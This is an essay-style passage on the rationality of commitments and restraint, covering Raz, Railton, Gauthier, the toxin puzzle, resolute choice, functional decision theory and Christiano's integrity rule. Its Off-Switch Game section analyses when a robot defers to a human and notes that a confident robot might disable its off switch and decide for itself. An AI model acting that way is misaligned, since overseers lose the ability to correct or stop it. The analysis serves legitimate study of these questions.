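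In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz explains how a commitment can exclude reasons from a decision as well as add weight to one side. Most reasons count for or against an act, and we weigh them against each other. An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one of Raz's examples, a man has promised his wife to make decisions about their son's education only in the son's interests. He is considering an expensive school whose fees would stop him from giving up his job to write a book. His promise requires him to leave the book out of the decision rather than weigh it against his son's interests.

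Suppose Ana has promised Ben a full account of both jobs, and treats the promise as a reason to leave her own gain out of the decision. The size of that gain then makes no difference, whereas with a penalty of 3 for misleading him, a large enough gain would still lead her to lie. Other kinds of reasons still count, even ones that are not especially weighty. If Ben has an operation tomorrow and his doctor advises against any worrying news today, she may wait. An exclusionary reason therefore rules out only some considerations, while an infinite penalty for misleading Ben would outweigh them all.

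Raz's definition is about acting on a reason, so Ana may consider what she would gain by lying as long as it doesn't influence what she does, though most people are probably safer not considering it.

Raz's examples suggest when it is sensible to set aside a good reason. In another of them, a woman receives an investment offer late at night, when she is too tired to trust her judgement, and decides not to act on her view of its merits. Ana may likewise know that she overrates the city whenever she stands to gain from it. In that case, she excludes her gain because doing so leads to better decisions, and she might stop if it no longer did. An exclusionary rule can therefore have an instrumental basis, even though the person who follows it doesn't calculate in each case.

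### A friend who would change if it stopped being best

Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" is in this position. She is committed to living in whatever way does the most good, but she doesn't insist on deciding by calculation, because calculation often gets in the way. Railton compares her to a tennis player whose obsession with winning makes him play badly. He wins more once he learns to become absorbed in the game itself. He would have given up the new approach if it had failed, but he now plays largely because he loves tennis.

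Railton illustrates the difference with two husbands. John explains his devotion to his wife, Anne, by saying that people should help when they are well placed to, and that he knows her needs better than anyone. Anne might be hurt to hear this. Juan says that he loves Linda. He adds that the world is better for having marriages like theirs, but only after a friend asks about needier people. He doesn't look after Linda in order to improve the world, but he meets what Railton calls a counterfactual condition, which is that he would try to live differently if he came to think his life morally indefensible.

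In Railton's example, Juan stays committed to Linda even when he could do more good elsewhere. They live apart and normally meet every other week. One week she seems depressed, so he makes an extra trip, although he knows the fare would do more good if he sent it to Oxfam to dig a well. Railton says Juan acts wrongly by the consequentialist standard. But if Juan were the kind of person who would send the money, he would be less devoted to Linda and perhaps more cynical and self-centred, and he might do less good over his whole life. Juan may therefore have the best character available to him, even though it sometimes leads him to knowingly do the wrong thing.

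Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, object that Railton removes the calculation from Juan's motives but leaves it in the conditions that govern the relationship. They think these conditions help determine what kind of relationship it is. If a colleague enjoys Ben's company but would drop him the day Ben left the firm, we would hesitate to call the colleague a friend, even if he never thinks about the firm over lunch.

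Railton anticipates part of this objection. People drift apart when one of them moves away or becomes too predictable, and we don't conclude that they were never friends. Nobody can put both a spouse and a child first whenever their needs conflict, yet people are devoted to both for their own sake. As he puts it, "contingency is not expendability". He also accepts that what a commitment depends on may matter, as well as how easily it ends. The objection seems strongest on this point. If Ana would end the friendship because Ben was cruel to her, he can keep it by not being cruel, but he can do nothing to save it if she would end it because a stranger would benefit more from her evenings.

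A consequentialist can reply that someone who is always ready to leave misses much of what makes friendship valuable. If real friendships are worth having, she should become the kind of person who stands by her friends, and she would then reconsider that disposition as a whole rather than each friendship separately. In *Friendship and consequentialism*, Conee (2001) maintains that every argument for a conflict between consequentialism and friendship fails, and that consequentialism encourages its reasonable followers to be "tremendously good friends".

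Woodcock (2010), in *When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?*, also doubts that the objection succeeds in principle, but he finds a practical difficulty. If Ana reviews her disposition too often, she is back to calculating about Ben. If she hardly ever reviews it, she will stick to it even when she could clearly do far more good some other way. Woodcock thinks a middle course is possible, though philosophers have no widely accepted account of where it lies. He also notes that, while many people are desperately poor, the chance to save lives outweighs much of the good that friendship does. He relies mainly on the assumption that people without close relationships burn out and then help others less. If that were Ana's only justification for keeping Ben as a friend, a cure for burnout would remove it.

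*The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism* describes another utilitarian strategy, called subsumption. Direct concern for particular people can form part of an ordinary utilitarian motive, so caring about Ben is one part of caring about everyone. Baker and Maguire partly accept this. If Ana helps Ben because it does the most good, the benefit to him is among her reasons. It would not be if she had helped him because a toy that gives random answers told her to. But if she gives people's interests weight according to how sure she is of helping them, she will favour a stranger over Ben whenever her evidence about the stranger is slightly better. Baker and Maguire suggest that a friend's concern should persist across the right range of circumstances, and that it should persist because she cares about the friend as such. Juan's loyalty may meet the first requirement. It meets the second if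 his love for Linda is enough to sustain it without his belief that such marriages improve the world.

### Asking what we should do

People can also cooperate without kindness, promises or any hope of reward. Suppose Ana and Ben have lost each other at a station and their phones are dead. Each can wait in the café or on the platform, and the café is much more pleasant.

| | Ben goes to the café | Ben goes to the platform |
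|---|---|---|
| Ana goes to the café | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Ana goes to the platform | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this the Hi-Lo game. Almost anyone would go to the café, but explaining why is surprisingly hard. Ana does better in the café only if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 11 chance that Ben will go there, and Ben's choice depends on hers in the same way. If each expected the other to go to the platform, both would be right to go there. Affection doesn't solve the puzzle, because if each adds the other's payoff to their own, the 10s become 20s and the 1s become 2s, and they face the same choice. They also have nothing to threaten each other with.

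Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and Natalie Gold have argued that people in this situation use team reasoning. Ana asks what she and Ben should do together, rather than what she should do given what Ben will probably do. The best combination is for both to go to the café, so she does her part. Gold and Sugden list the premises of this reasoning: we are the members of a group, each of us identifies with it and wants to achieve its aim as fully as possible, and one combination of actions achieves that best.

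The same reasoning can keep Ana honest in the last week of the tips. Two honest tips give the pair a total of 6, one gives 5 and none gives 2, so if their aim is the highest total, both should be honest. Ana has to see the problem as one for both of them, and Bacharach emphasised that people may or may not do this. She needn't like Ben or expect anything from him later. Sugden puts more weight on assurance. In his view, Ana has reason to do her part only if she has reason to believe that Ben will do his.

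Team reasoning differs from steering because Ana treats Ben's choice as his share of a joint plan, not as something for her to bring about. This also makes it hard to justify hiding the drawback of the city job, since Ben can't knowingly join a plan to deceive him. But a team's aim can be unfair to one of its members. If the best total gave Ana 20 and Ben nothing, a team reasoner who looked only at the total would expect him to accept it. In later work, Sugden avoids this by looking for benefits to each person.

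### How Ben could tell

Ben learns little about Ana's reasons from an honest tip in the first week, since even a selfish Ana would give him one if she expected him to copy her. He learns more from situations where different reasons would lead her to act differently.

| Why Ana is honest | In the last week | If a lie would help Ben | What could end her honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays her | Misleads him | Lies if it also pays her | A change in the payoffs |
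| She is fond of him | Honest, if fond enough | Lies | Loss of affection, or a lie that would help him |
| She is committed to honesty | Honest | Honest | Ben's releasing her, or a reason outside the scope of her commitment |
| Honesty is the best disposition to have | Honest, while she keeps the disposition | Honest, while she keeps the disposition | Evidence that another disposition would do more good |
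| It is her part of what they should do together | Honest, if she expects the same of him | Honest, if he has to be able to join in the plan | No longer seeing them as a team |

Ben could also notice what Ana tries to find out. Suppose a lie would gain her 2 but lose her 4 later if Ben checked the tip, and there is a 60% chance that he will check. Lying is worth 2 − 0.6 × 4, or −0.4, so an instrumental Ana is honest. But knowing in advance whether he will check would be worth up to 0.8 to her, because four times in ten she could lie safely and gain 2. A committed Ana has no use for this information, and would have to ask Ben if she wanted to be released from her promise.

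Ana could go to the café without reasoning as part of a team. She might assume that Ben will choose at random, which makes the café worth 5 to her and the platform 0.5. To separate the two explanations, suppose the station has two identical coffee stalls, where meeting is worth 10 to each of them, and a bookshop, where it is worth 9. They have no way of agreeing on which stall. If Ana thinks Ben will choose at random among the three, a stall is worth about 3.3 to her and the bookshop 3, so she goes to a stall. If she thinks Ben reasons the same way, she still goes to a stall. A team reasoner goes to the bookshop, because two people who each pick a stall will meet only half the time, for an average of 5, whereas both can find the bookshop and get 9.

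Ana's behaviour when nobody can observe her is the hardest to test. Ben's sister could secretly check the tips that Ana believes nobody can check, but an instrumental Ana who suspected this would be honest until she was sure the checks had stopped. The test would also require the sister to deceive Ana. Juan's sort of loyalty is hard to test for a different reason, which is that it may not change when he acts in secret or meets someone for the last time. Linda would have to know what he would do if he became convinced that people like him do more good without marriages like theirs, and he may not know that himself.

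## Can it be rational to bind yourself to a commitment?

If Ana cares only about her own payoff, she misleads Ben in the last of their five weeks of tips, because she gets 5 for misleading him and 3 for being honest. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that someone like her would do better overall by being the kind of person who is honest even then. If he is right, selfish people have a reason to commit to cooperating, and to keep that commitment even when they would gain by breaking it.

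### When constrained maximisers do better

Gauthier's straightforward maximiser does whatever best serves her own aims, given what she expects others to do. His constrained maximiser does her part in a joint plan if the plan is fair, leaves her better off than if everyone acted independently, and involves people she expects to cooperate. She misleads anyone she takes for a straightforward maximiser. But if Ben gives her an honest tip first, she gives him an honest one in return, even though she already has what she wanted from him.

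Constraint benefits people only if they can read each other fairly well. Gauthier assumes they are "translucent", so that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not perfectly. Suppose someone who exploits another person gets 1 and the victim gets 0. Two people who cooperate get u'' each, and two who defect get u' each, where 0 < u' < u'' < 1. Let r be the constrained maximisers' share of the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one he meets.

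Someone whose every encounter ended in mutual defection would get u'. A constrained maximiser gains u'' − u' over this when she meets another and they recognise each other, and loses u' when a straightforward maximiser fools her. A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − u' whenever he fools a constrained one. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

Constrained: u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'

Straightforward: u' + rq(1 − u')

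The first is larger when

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/[r(u'' − u')]

The first term on the right compares what a cheat gains with what cooperators gain. The second represents the risk of being cheated, which grows as constrained maximisers become rarer.

If u' is 1/3, u'' is 2/3 and half the population is constrained, the two terms are 2 and 1, so p/q must exceed 3. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, a constrained maximiser expects about 0.43 and a straightforward one 0.40. If q rises to 0.3, the straightforward maximiser does better, expecting about 0.43 against 0.42. Ana and Ben's tips are slightly more favourable to constraint, because dividing their payoffs by 5 makes u' 0.2 and u'' 0.6, so p/q need only exceed 2.5.

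Constrained maximisers do badly when they are rare. If u' is 1/3 and u'' is 2/3, p/q must exceed 11 when only one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, and it must exceed 2 even when nearly everyone is. Ana would therefore be unwise to become the first constrained maximiser in a town of cheats, however well she reads people.

The formula also treats p and q as separate numbers, though both depend on how well people judge character. Suppose everyone has the same probability s of reading a stranger's disposition correctly, independently of how the stranger reads them. Then p is s × s and q is 1 − s, and with half the population constrained, p/q exceeds 3 only if s is above about 79%. Franssen, in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the argument by allowing for accidental exploitation. For example, Ana could trust Ben while Ben, who is also constrained, mistakes her for a cheat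 and defects. Including such cases lowers the necessary accuracy to 75% here, because Ana gets 0 and Ben gets 1, which averages more than the 1/3 each would get if both defected.

Franssen nevertheless thinks that the argument fails as an account of strategic choice. It applies, in his view, only to a single person entering a population of people who follow fixed rules rather than choosing rationally. If Ben is choosing his disposition too, r is Ana's guess about what he will choose, and he is making the same guess about her. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, these are their expected payoffs, Ana's first:

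| | Ben becomes constrained | Ben stays straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| Ana becomes constrained | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.27, 0.47 |
| Ana stays straightforward | 0.47, 0.27 | 0.33, 0.33 |

Ana should become constrained only if she thinks there is more than one chance in three that Ben will, and Ben faces the same choice. Both should therefore become constrained if each expects the other to, but neither should if neither expects it. So the argument shows that two rational people could both choose constraint, but not that they will.

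Gauthier's argument also gives Ana no reason to be honest with someone who can't read her or has nothing to offer her, such as a confused elderly neighbour who would believe anything. The argument is about dealings between people who are useful to each other, which leaves out many of the people who are easiest to steer.

### From a good disposition to a rational act

MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* divides Gauthier's argument into two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the disposition to cooperate with others who have it, because having the disposition brings the highest utility one can attain in practice. Second, once someone has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Most critics have attacked the second step.

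Suppose Ben gives his tip on Monday and Ana gives hers on Tuesday. Ben can tell in advance whether Ana will be honest, and he is honest only if she will be. If Ana is straightforward, Ben misleads her, she misleads him in return, and she ends up with 1. If she is constrained, they are both honest and she ends up with 3. But by Tuesday she already has Ben's honest tip, so she would get 5 by misleading him and only 3 by being honest. Being constrained therefore leaves her 2 better off than being straightforward, even though it leads her to choose an act that leaves her 2 worse off than the alternative.

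Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), has the same structure. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which would reach your account tomorrow morning. You may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a bet that you would lose by not drinking.

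Most people would happily drink the toxin for a million dollars, but the prize is for intending at midnight to drink it the next afternoon. By that afternoon they either have the money or they don't, so drinking would only make them ill for a day. Anyone who sees this at midnight expects not to drink, and it is hard to intend to do something you are confident you won't do. So the reward may go to people who are slightly irrational. Someone with a superstitious fear that the money would bring bad luck unless he drank could easily form the intention, though he couldn't plan to have the fear.

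Derek Parfit's robbery example shows an even wider gap between disposition and act. A robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children if he refuses. The man expects the robber to kill them all even if he obeys, so that they can't describe the getaway car to the police, who will arrive in about fifteen minutes. He takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, then staggers about, telling the robber that he loves his children and would therefore like them killed. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best course is to leave.

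It was rational for the man to take the drug, but that doesn't make it rational for him to invite someone to shoot his children. In the same way, Ana may have an excellent reason to become honest and still be acting irrationally on Tuesday. Gauthier could answer that the drugged man isn't reasoning at all, whereas Ana is carrying out a plan that she did well to adopt. That difference is real, but the plan achieved its purpose on Monday, and if Ana cares only about her payoff, she still needs a reason to carry out the rest of it.

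Critics have added that if a selfish Ana may choose her dispositions by how much they benefit her, she should choose again on Monday evening. Constraint was the better disposition while Ben was making up his mind, but straightforwardness is better once he has. If Ben can tell what her dispositions are, he will notice on Monday morning that she is willing to change back. She therefore needs a disposition that she wouldn't drop even when dropping it would benefit her, and on Monday evening she will have no selfish reason to keep that one either.

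### Changing the payoffs, or keeping to the plan

Ana could give herself a reason to be honest on Tuesday by leaving Ben a deposit that she forfeits if he catches her misleading him. If he would catch her one time in four, the deposit must exceed 8 to outweigh the gain of 2 from misleading him. People use such devices on themselves, for example by joining a pension scheme with a penalty for early withdrawal, and Odysseus went further when he had his crew tie him to the mast. But the deposit doesn't change Ana's motives, and she will mislead Ben as soon as she stands to gain more than a quarter of it.

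Gauthier and Edward McClennen argue instead that she needs no deposit. In their view, a person acts rationally if she follows the way of deliberating that best serves her concerns, which is not always to pick the best act at each moment. Someone who deliberates that way gets nothing from the billionaire, while someone who resolutely carries out her plans gets a million dollars and a day of illness. They conclude that if she did well to plan to drink the toxin, rationality requires her to drink it. Many people find this conclusion so implausible that they reject the theory.

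McClennen calls this resolute choice, and it is useful in other cases too. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, gives an example with an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A gambler who dislikes unknown odds would rather bet £100 on red than on black or on yellow. Someone is about to toss a coin. If the gambler plans to bet on black after heads and yellow after tails, he has exactly one chance in three of winning, whatever the mixture, and he also gets a £2 bonus. But once the coin has landed he faces unknown odds again, so he would switch to red and give up the bonus. If he foresees this, he will accept an offer to fix the same pair of bets in advance with a bonus of only £1. He then ends up £1 worse off than if he had followed his original plan, whichever ball is drawn.

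A resolute gambler sticks to his plan and gets the £2, but he gives up separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. After heads, he bets on black partly because he would have bet on yellow after tails. Jaffray also doubts whether people can choose like this, since the later self must obey an earlier self with whom he now disagrees. He answers that the two selves share some interests and can't hide their intentions from each other. He suggests a weaker commitment too, in which each self refuses only those choices that belong to no undominated plan. This prevents a money pump, but the choices may still combine into a plan that is worse than another whatever happens.

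The gambler's later self has a reason to cooperate that Ana's lacks. If he keeps to his plan, he always ends up richer than if he had taken the offer in advance. If Ana keeps to hers on Tuesday, she is better off than if she had never made it, but worse off than if she breaks it that day.

This difference matters for Michael Bratman's theory of plans. Bratman thinks people are planning creatures who are under some rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. He also thinks a planner should consider how she will see things at the end of the plan, and should normally not change it if she will regret the change.

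Bratman's view leads to sensible advice about temptation, as in Warren Quinn's story of the self-torturer. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 that passes a current through his body. Once a week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each step seems worth taking, but by the end he would be in agony that no amount of money could make up for. On Bratman's view, he should plan to stop at some tolerable setting and then stop there, because he would regret repeatedly revising the plan.

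The same test doesn't give a selfish Ana a reason to keep her commitment. On Wednesday she won't regret having misled Ben on Tuesday, since she will have 5, just as nobody who poured away the toxin would regret it the next day. Bratman's account therefore gives stronger support to commitments that protect Ana from her own weakness than to commitments that protect Ben from her. In later work, he suggests that someone whose plan conflicts with her present preferences may be under rational pressure to change those preferences.

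Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that plans are essential, even for resisting temptation. Someone who takes a break from an important memo to look at the internet can always spend one more second there without jeopardising the memo, but if he keeps reasoning this way, he will fail to finish. He needs to stop in good time, but he may not need to have planned when. They suggest that the goal of finishing the memo permits him, at some moments, to do something other than what would be best at that moment. Friendship might work the same way, if being a good friend to Ben requires Ana to pass up enough of her chances to gain at his expense, even though no single chance would determine whether she is a good friend.

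### Choosing a procedure

Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, Ana treats her decision as the output of a procedure. She asks which output would have the best results wherever it matters, including in the minds of people who predict her by working through the same reasoning.

Suppose Ben does this and predicts her correctly with probability s, and that he gives an honest tip exactly when he expects one from her. If Ana is honest, she gets 3 when he has predicted her correctly and 0 when he hasn't. If she misleads him, she gets 1 when he has predicted her correctly and 5 when he hasn't. Her expected payoffs are:

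Honest: 3s

Misleading: s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s

Honesty is better if s is above 5/7, or about 71%. Ben's tip arrived the day before, but this makes no difference because he based it on what her procedure would do on Tuesday. By the same reasoning, she would drink the toxin if the billionaire decided whether to pay by predicting, reliably enough, whether she would drink it. Gauthier's second step lacked a way of evaluating the act itself that ranks it best, and this theory provides one.

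It requires Ana to ask what would have followed if her procedure had produced a different answer, even though a fixed procedure with fixed inputs can produce only one. Reasoning about what would be true if something logically impossible happened is hard, and decision theorists have no generally accepted account of how to do it.

The theory's advice also depends on how Ben makes his predictions. If he works through Ana's reasoning, she should be honest. If he trusts her because her sister was always honest with him, the way she makes decisions has no effect on his prediction, and she should mislead him, even if that method of prediction is just as accurate. Ana may not know which method he uses.

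It is also unclear from which point in time she should judge her choice. On Tuesday, she has to set aside that Ben's tip has already arrived and choose as she would have wanted to on Monday. If she should judge as if it were Monday, perhaps she should go back further, to a time when she didn't know whether she or Ben would have the better tips, or even which of them she would be. The further back she goes, the more impartial her choices become, and a selfish person will want to know why she should stop at any particular point.

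A selfish Ana wouldn't need any of these theories if she came to care about being honest. On Tuesday she would then prefer 3 with a clear conscience to 5 without one, and her honest tip would be rational by any standard that lets people care about whatever they like. Gauthier can't rest his case on this, because he wants to give a reason to comply even to people who don't already care. But someone who only wants to deal well with Ben has the practical problem of learning to care more, and she can work on that without showing that honesty is rational for people who don't care.

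### Acting as if Ben could see

*Integrity for consequentialists*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes another way Ana could stay honest without a change of heart. She could choose as if everyone would then know what kind of person she is.

The imagined knowledge applies even to choices people have already made. When Christiano considers passing on your secret, he weighs the harm of your never having told him, even though you did. On Tuesday, Ana imagines that if she misleads Ben, he would have misled her on Monday. Misleading him is then worth 1 and honesty 3, so she is honest.

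Ben's opinion of Ana actually depends on how she has treated him before, how similar people have treated him, her reputation, his reasoning about what she is likely to do, and the signs of character he picks up from her manner, not on her future choices themselves. Christiano argues that each of these factors gives her a reason to act with integrity. For example, her choice affects her reputation, and if Ben judges character without bias, he is more likely to think she would mislead him if she is the kind of person who would. Since these factors account for all of Ben's expectations, Christiano thinks that replacing them with one imaginary influence leads to much the same decisions. He acknowledges that some of them count only because he uses updateless decision theory, a relative of functional decision theory. If Ana considered only the effects of her choice, she would leave out how honest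 Ben's old friends were with him, because her choice can't change that.

Christiano then argues that Ana has little more reason to tell a lie that Ben would probably never discover, because people who caught it would judge her more harshly. Their opinion of her would fall about ten times as far for a lie with a 5% chance of detection as for one with a 50% chance. Deterring such lies takes a penalty ten times as large. Ben also catches only a tenth as many, so each one tells him more about how people behave when they think they are safe. And people are especially suspicious of someone who cheats when he probably won't get caught, because they think it reveals his real character.

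Ana would gain 0.8 by hiding the drawback of the city job. If Ben has an even chance of finding out, and she would lose 2 if he did, her expected loss is 1, which is more than she gains by lying. Her expected loss is the same if he has a 5% chance of finding out and she would lose 20. On this argument, integrity leaves her worse off only in extreme cases, where nobody could learn of the lie, guess her character or predict her reasoning.

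The argument is weaker if there is a limit to how severely Ben can punish Ana. Christiano allows that larger punishments may be disproportionately burdensome to impose, which would weaken the effect. Ben can also end the friendship only once. If Ana would lose 10 when the friendship ended and Ben has no harsher punishment, a 5% chance of detection gives her an expected loss of 0.5, and she is better off lying.

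Christiano's rule doesn't make promises unbreakable. He would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would give away something he wanted to keep private. He thinks people who treat their word as sacred hardly ever give it, and that someone bound only by the letter of his promises isn't a much better ally than someone with no scruples. He aims to be someone others are predictably glad to have dealt with.

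One critic replied in the discussion that an ideal utilitarian needs no such concept, because she already counts how her acts affect other people's trust. For ordinary people, he added, trust depends on ordinary standards. Friends promise to be there for each other no matter what, and someone who specified the conditions under which he would leave would seem odd and untrustworthy. Christiano answered that the promise is straightforward if the speaker means what people will understand by it. He also said that the critic's ideal utilitarian should try to stop being one as soon as possible, because in some situations people help only those they expect to keep their side of a bargain.

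Hoffman, in *Taking integrity literally*, agrees with much of this but sees a danger in giving other people's opinions so much weight. Suppose someone is hiding a Jewish family from the Nazis, and his neighbours would be bitterly disappointed if they found out. Under the rule, their disappointment seems to count against hiding the family. Christiano replied that he would need to imagine the neighbours knowing only that he would defy them if he disagreed with them as deeply as a dissident does. Hoffman objects that a regime that demands conformity punishes this kind of independence. A violent enough group could then use the rule to make a person give up his principles, by treating them as signs of disloyalty. Hoffman thinks the neighbours' disappointment should have practical weight, since they might inform on the person hiding the family, but almost no moral weight.

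Hoffman also describes a kind of integrity that depends less on being observed. He wants his friends to know that if everyone else abandoned them, he wouldn't automatically do the same. When he told people his arrival time, he used to underestimate how late he would be. He largely corrected this by separating the question of when he would arrive from his wish to be on time. Ana similarly needs to separate her estimates of which job suits Ben from her wish for him to move, because she gains 2 if he does. Imagining that Ben could see her choice won't help if she has already talked herself into believing that the city is best for him.

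Six years later, Christiano still broadly endorsed his rule and thought some of the consequentialist arguments for it had become stronger. But he no longer believed that consequences were the only standard for judging such a principle. He thought his earlier attempts to fit moral intuitions into a consequentialist justification had involved some motivated reasoning and philosophical error. He had also become reluctant to retaliate against people who hadn't agreed to it in advance.

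### The two surgeons

Someone who keeps a rule for its consequences may always find an argument that the current case is an exception. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* illustrates this with the example of two equally skilled surgeons in a city short of organs for transplant. Neither would ever kill a patient for organs, Andrew because he finds murder abhorrent and almost unthinkable, and Bob because discovery would ruin him and discredit consequentialism. Most people would rather have Andrew operate on them.

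Andrew would have to abandon the basis of his morality before he killed a patient, whereas Bob would only have to underestimate the risk of discovery, or judge correctly that there was none. If patients can sense this difference, Bob loses work and money that he could have put to good use. By his own standards, he should therefore acquire a real aversion to murder, though he can remain a consequentialist about everything else.

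How far to take this depends on how valuable the extra trust is and how often the constraint will stop him from doing what is best. It will rarely stop Bob, because a surgeon hardly ever has the chance to save several lives by an undetectable murder. A rule against steering her friends would restrict Ana more, since a chance to steer Ben comes up in most conversations. The change should also be close to irrevocable, or others will suspect that a strong enough argument could reverse it. This standard is more demanding than the one Railton set for Juan, who would change his life if he came to think it morally indefensible. The article leaves open which AI systems the argument would apply to.

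Readers asked why Bob shouldn't just imitate Andrew, since he would have the same patients and could still commit murder in the rare case that called for it. The reply was that people talk about their moral views and are fairly good at reading one another, so a consequentialist may be unable to seem like a perfect deontologist without being one. In Gauthier's terms, imitators raise q, and a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 was enough to make constraint a losing choice. The argument for constraint therefore fails wherever good imitations are common, and experiments have to establish how common they are.

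One commenter suggested that emotion might reveal the imitator, since a person who thinks lying is wrong in itself gets angry at a lie, while a consequentialist only disapproves of it. Another pointed out that consequentialists have feelings too. Killing patients for their organs would do enormous damage to trust in medicine, so Bob could be as outraged by the idea as Andrew. But his patients couldn't infer from his sincere outrage what he would do if the damage were certain not to occur.

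Even if imitation fails, Bob may be unable to change. A commenter compared his position to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because of the potential gain. Seeing that a belief would be useful doesn't produce it, just as seeing that an intention would earn a million dollars doesn't produce the intention. The article suggests that Bob follow common-sense moral intuitions instead of overriding them, but another commenter thought this too weak to make the change irrevocable. Keeping an aversion is probably easier than acquiring one, and the article adds that most self-described consequentialists already have some.

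Habit may bind a person more firmly than a decision does. Hoffman says that when he wants something from people, the plans that occur to him involve telling them why, and that hiding something feels like an extra, unnatural step. An honest person with a murderer at the door might shut it quickly, yell at the man to go away or try to fight him off. Hoffman says the honest person may lie if he thinks of it, but shouldn't try to become someone who thinks of it sooner. If Ana trained herself this way for years, she could end up with a commitment that no single decision could have given her.

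Ana would still have to convince Ben that she is committed to honesty. If she explains that she became honest because people trust honest friends more, she reminds him that she chooses her character by its results. One reader said the article made consequentialists sound like charming sociopaths who copy other people's behaviour for hidden ends, but could also see the proposal as a fair deal between consequentialists and everyone else. A record of small sacrifices won't convince Ben either. If his trust is worth 10 to an instrumental Ana, she will pass any test of her honesty that requires her to give up less than 10, just as a committed Ana would. He could tell them apart only by a test that required a larger sacrifice, and most friendships never include one.

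## Does restraint make an agent less effective?

An agent can be effective at reaching her own aims, at making someone else better off, or at doing well against competitors. Restraint may help with one of these and hurt another. In the conversation about the two jobs, honesty lowered Ana's payoff by 0.8. If nobody reacts to a rule, it can never raise her payoff by her own estimates, because without the rule she could still do everything it permits. Restraint can therefore make her more effective only if her estimates leave something out or if other people respond to her restraint, as Ben does when he trusts her.

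### Asking someone who knows better

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to press the off switch. Acting is worth some amount U to her, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. A rational person lets the plan go ahead exactly when U is positive. If the robot waits, it carries out the good plans and is stopped before the bad ones. As long as it thinks both kinds are possible, waiting is the best of its three options.

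Ana could reason in the same way. Suppose she is thinking of enrolling Ben on an evening course and paying a deposit from his account. If the course suits him, it is worth 4 to him, and if it doesn't, he loses 5. She thinks there is a 60% chance that it suits him, so enrolling him without asking gives him an expected

0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4

If she instead tells him what she knows about the course, and he accepts only when it suits him, he can expect

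0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4

Ben isn't perfectly rational, though. Suppose he makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether or not the course suits him. Asking him is then worth

0.6 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 5 × e = 2.4 − 4.4e

This is more than 0.4 as long as e is below about 45%, so Ben only has to choose slightly better than chance. If he decided by tossing a coin, asking would be worth 0.2, and Ana would do better to enrol him without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot never gains by waiting for a person's decision if it treats her as an ordinary part of the environment, whose decision is random and unrelated to what she wants. Someone who sees Ben only as a cause of outcomes therefore risks ignoring her best evidence about what is good for him.

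People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To allow for this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who accepts a plan with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 2, Ben would turn down a suitable course about 12% of the time and accept an unsuitable one about 8% of the time, and asking him would be worth about 1.96.

The case for asking gets weaker as Ana becomes more confident:

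| Ana's confidence that the course suits Ben | Value of enrolling him without asking | Asking is better if he errs less often than |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 45% |
| 90% | 3.1 | 12% |
| 99% | 3.91 | 1.2% |
| 100% | 4 | Never better |

If Ana is certain that the course suits Ben, asking him can at best equal enrolling him, and only if he never makes a mistake. This argument therefore supports only instrumental restraint. Ana consults Ben because he is a good source of information about what benefits him, and she has no reason to continue once she thinks she knows. She might also find a better source. If she could learn for certain from his diary whether the course suits him, she could read it and decide for him, which would be worth the full 2.4 whatever his error rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, that a robot with other ways to learn might disable its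 off switch, gather the information and decide for itself.

In practice, people who feel certain are often wrong. Yudkowsky has warned that people greatly overestimate how well they can optimise other people's lives. Someone may hear that a woman he barely knows is doing a PhD and immediately start working out how to talk her into leaving. Suppose Ana is 99% sure about the course when her evidence justifies only 60%, and Ben is wrong one time in twenty. If she enrols him without asking, he gains 0.4 on average, compared with 2.18 if she asks.

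If Ana knows that she tends to be overconfident, she has an instrumental reason to ask even when she feels sure. But making her doubt everything would go too far. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies is more willing to wait but less useful, because it is worse at choosing what to propose. The loss is greater when it has more options.

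### Help that people come to expect

Ben may also behave differently because he expects Ana to help. In *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, an essay from 1975 that a journal reprinted in 2025, the economist James Buchanan describes someone whose willingness to help gives others a reason to exploit it. Suppose Ben is out of work and Ana can support him. In what Buchanan calls the active version of the dilemma, the payoffs have this pattern, with Ana's first:

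| | Ben looks for work | Ben doesn't look |
|---|---|---|
| Ana gives nothing | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Ana supports him | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |

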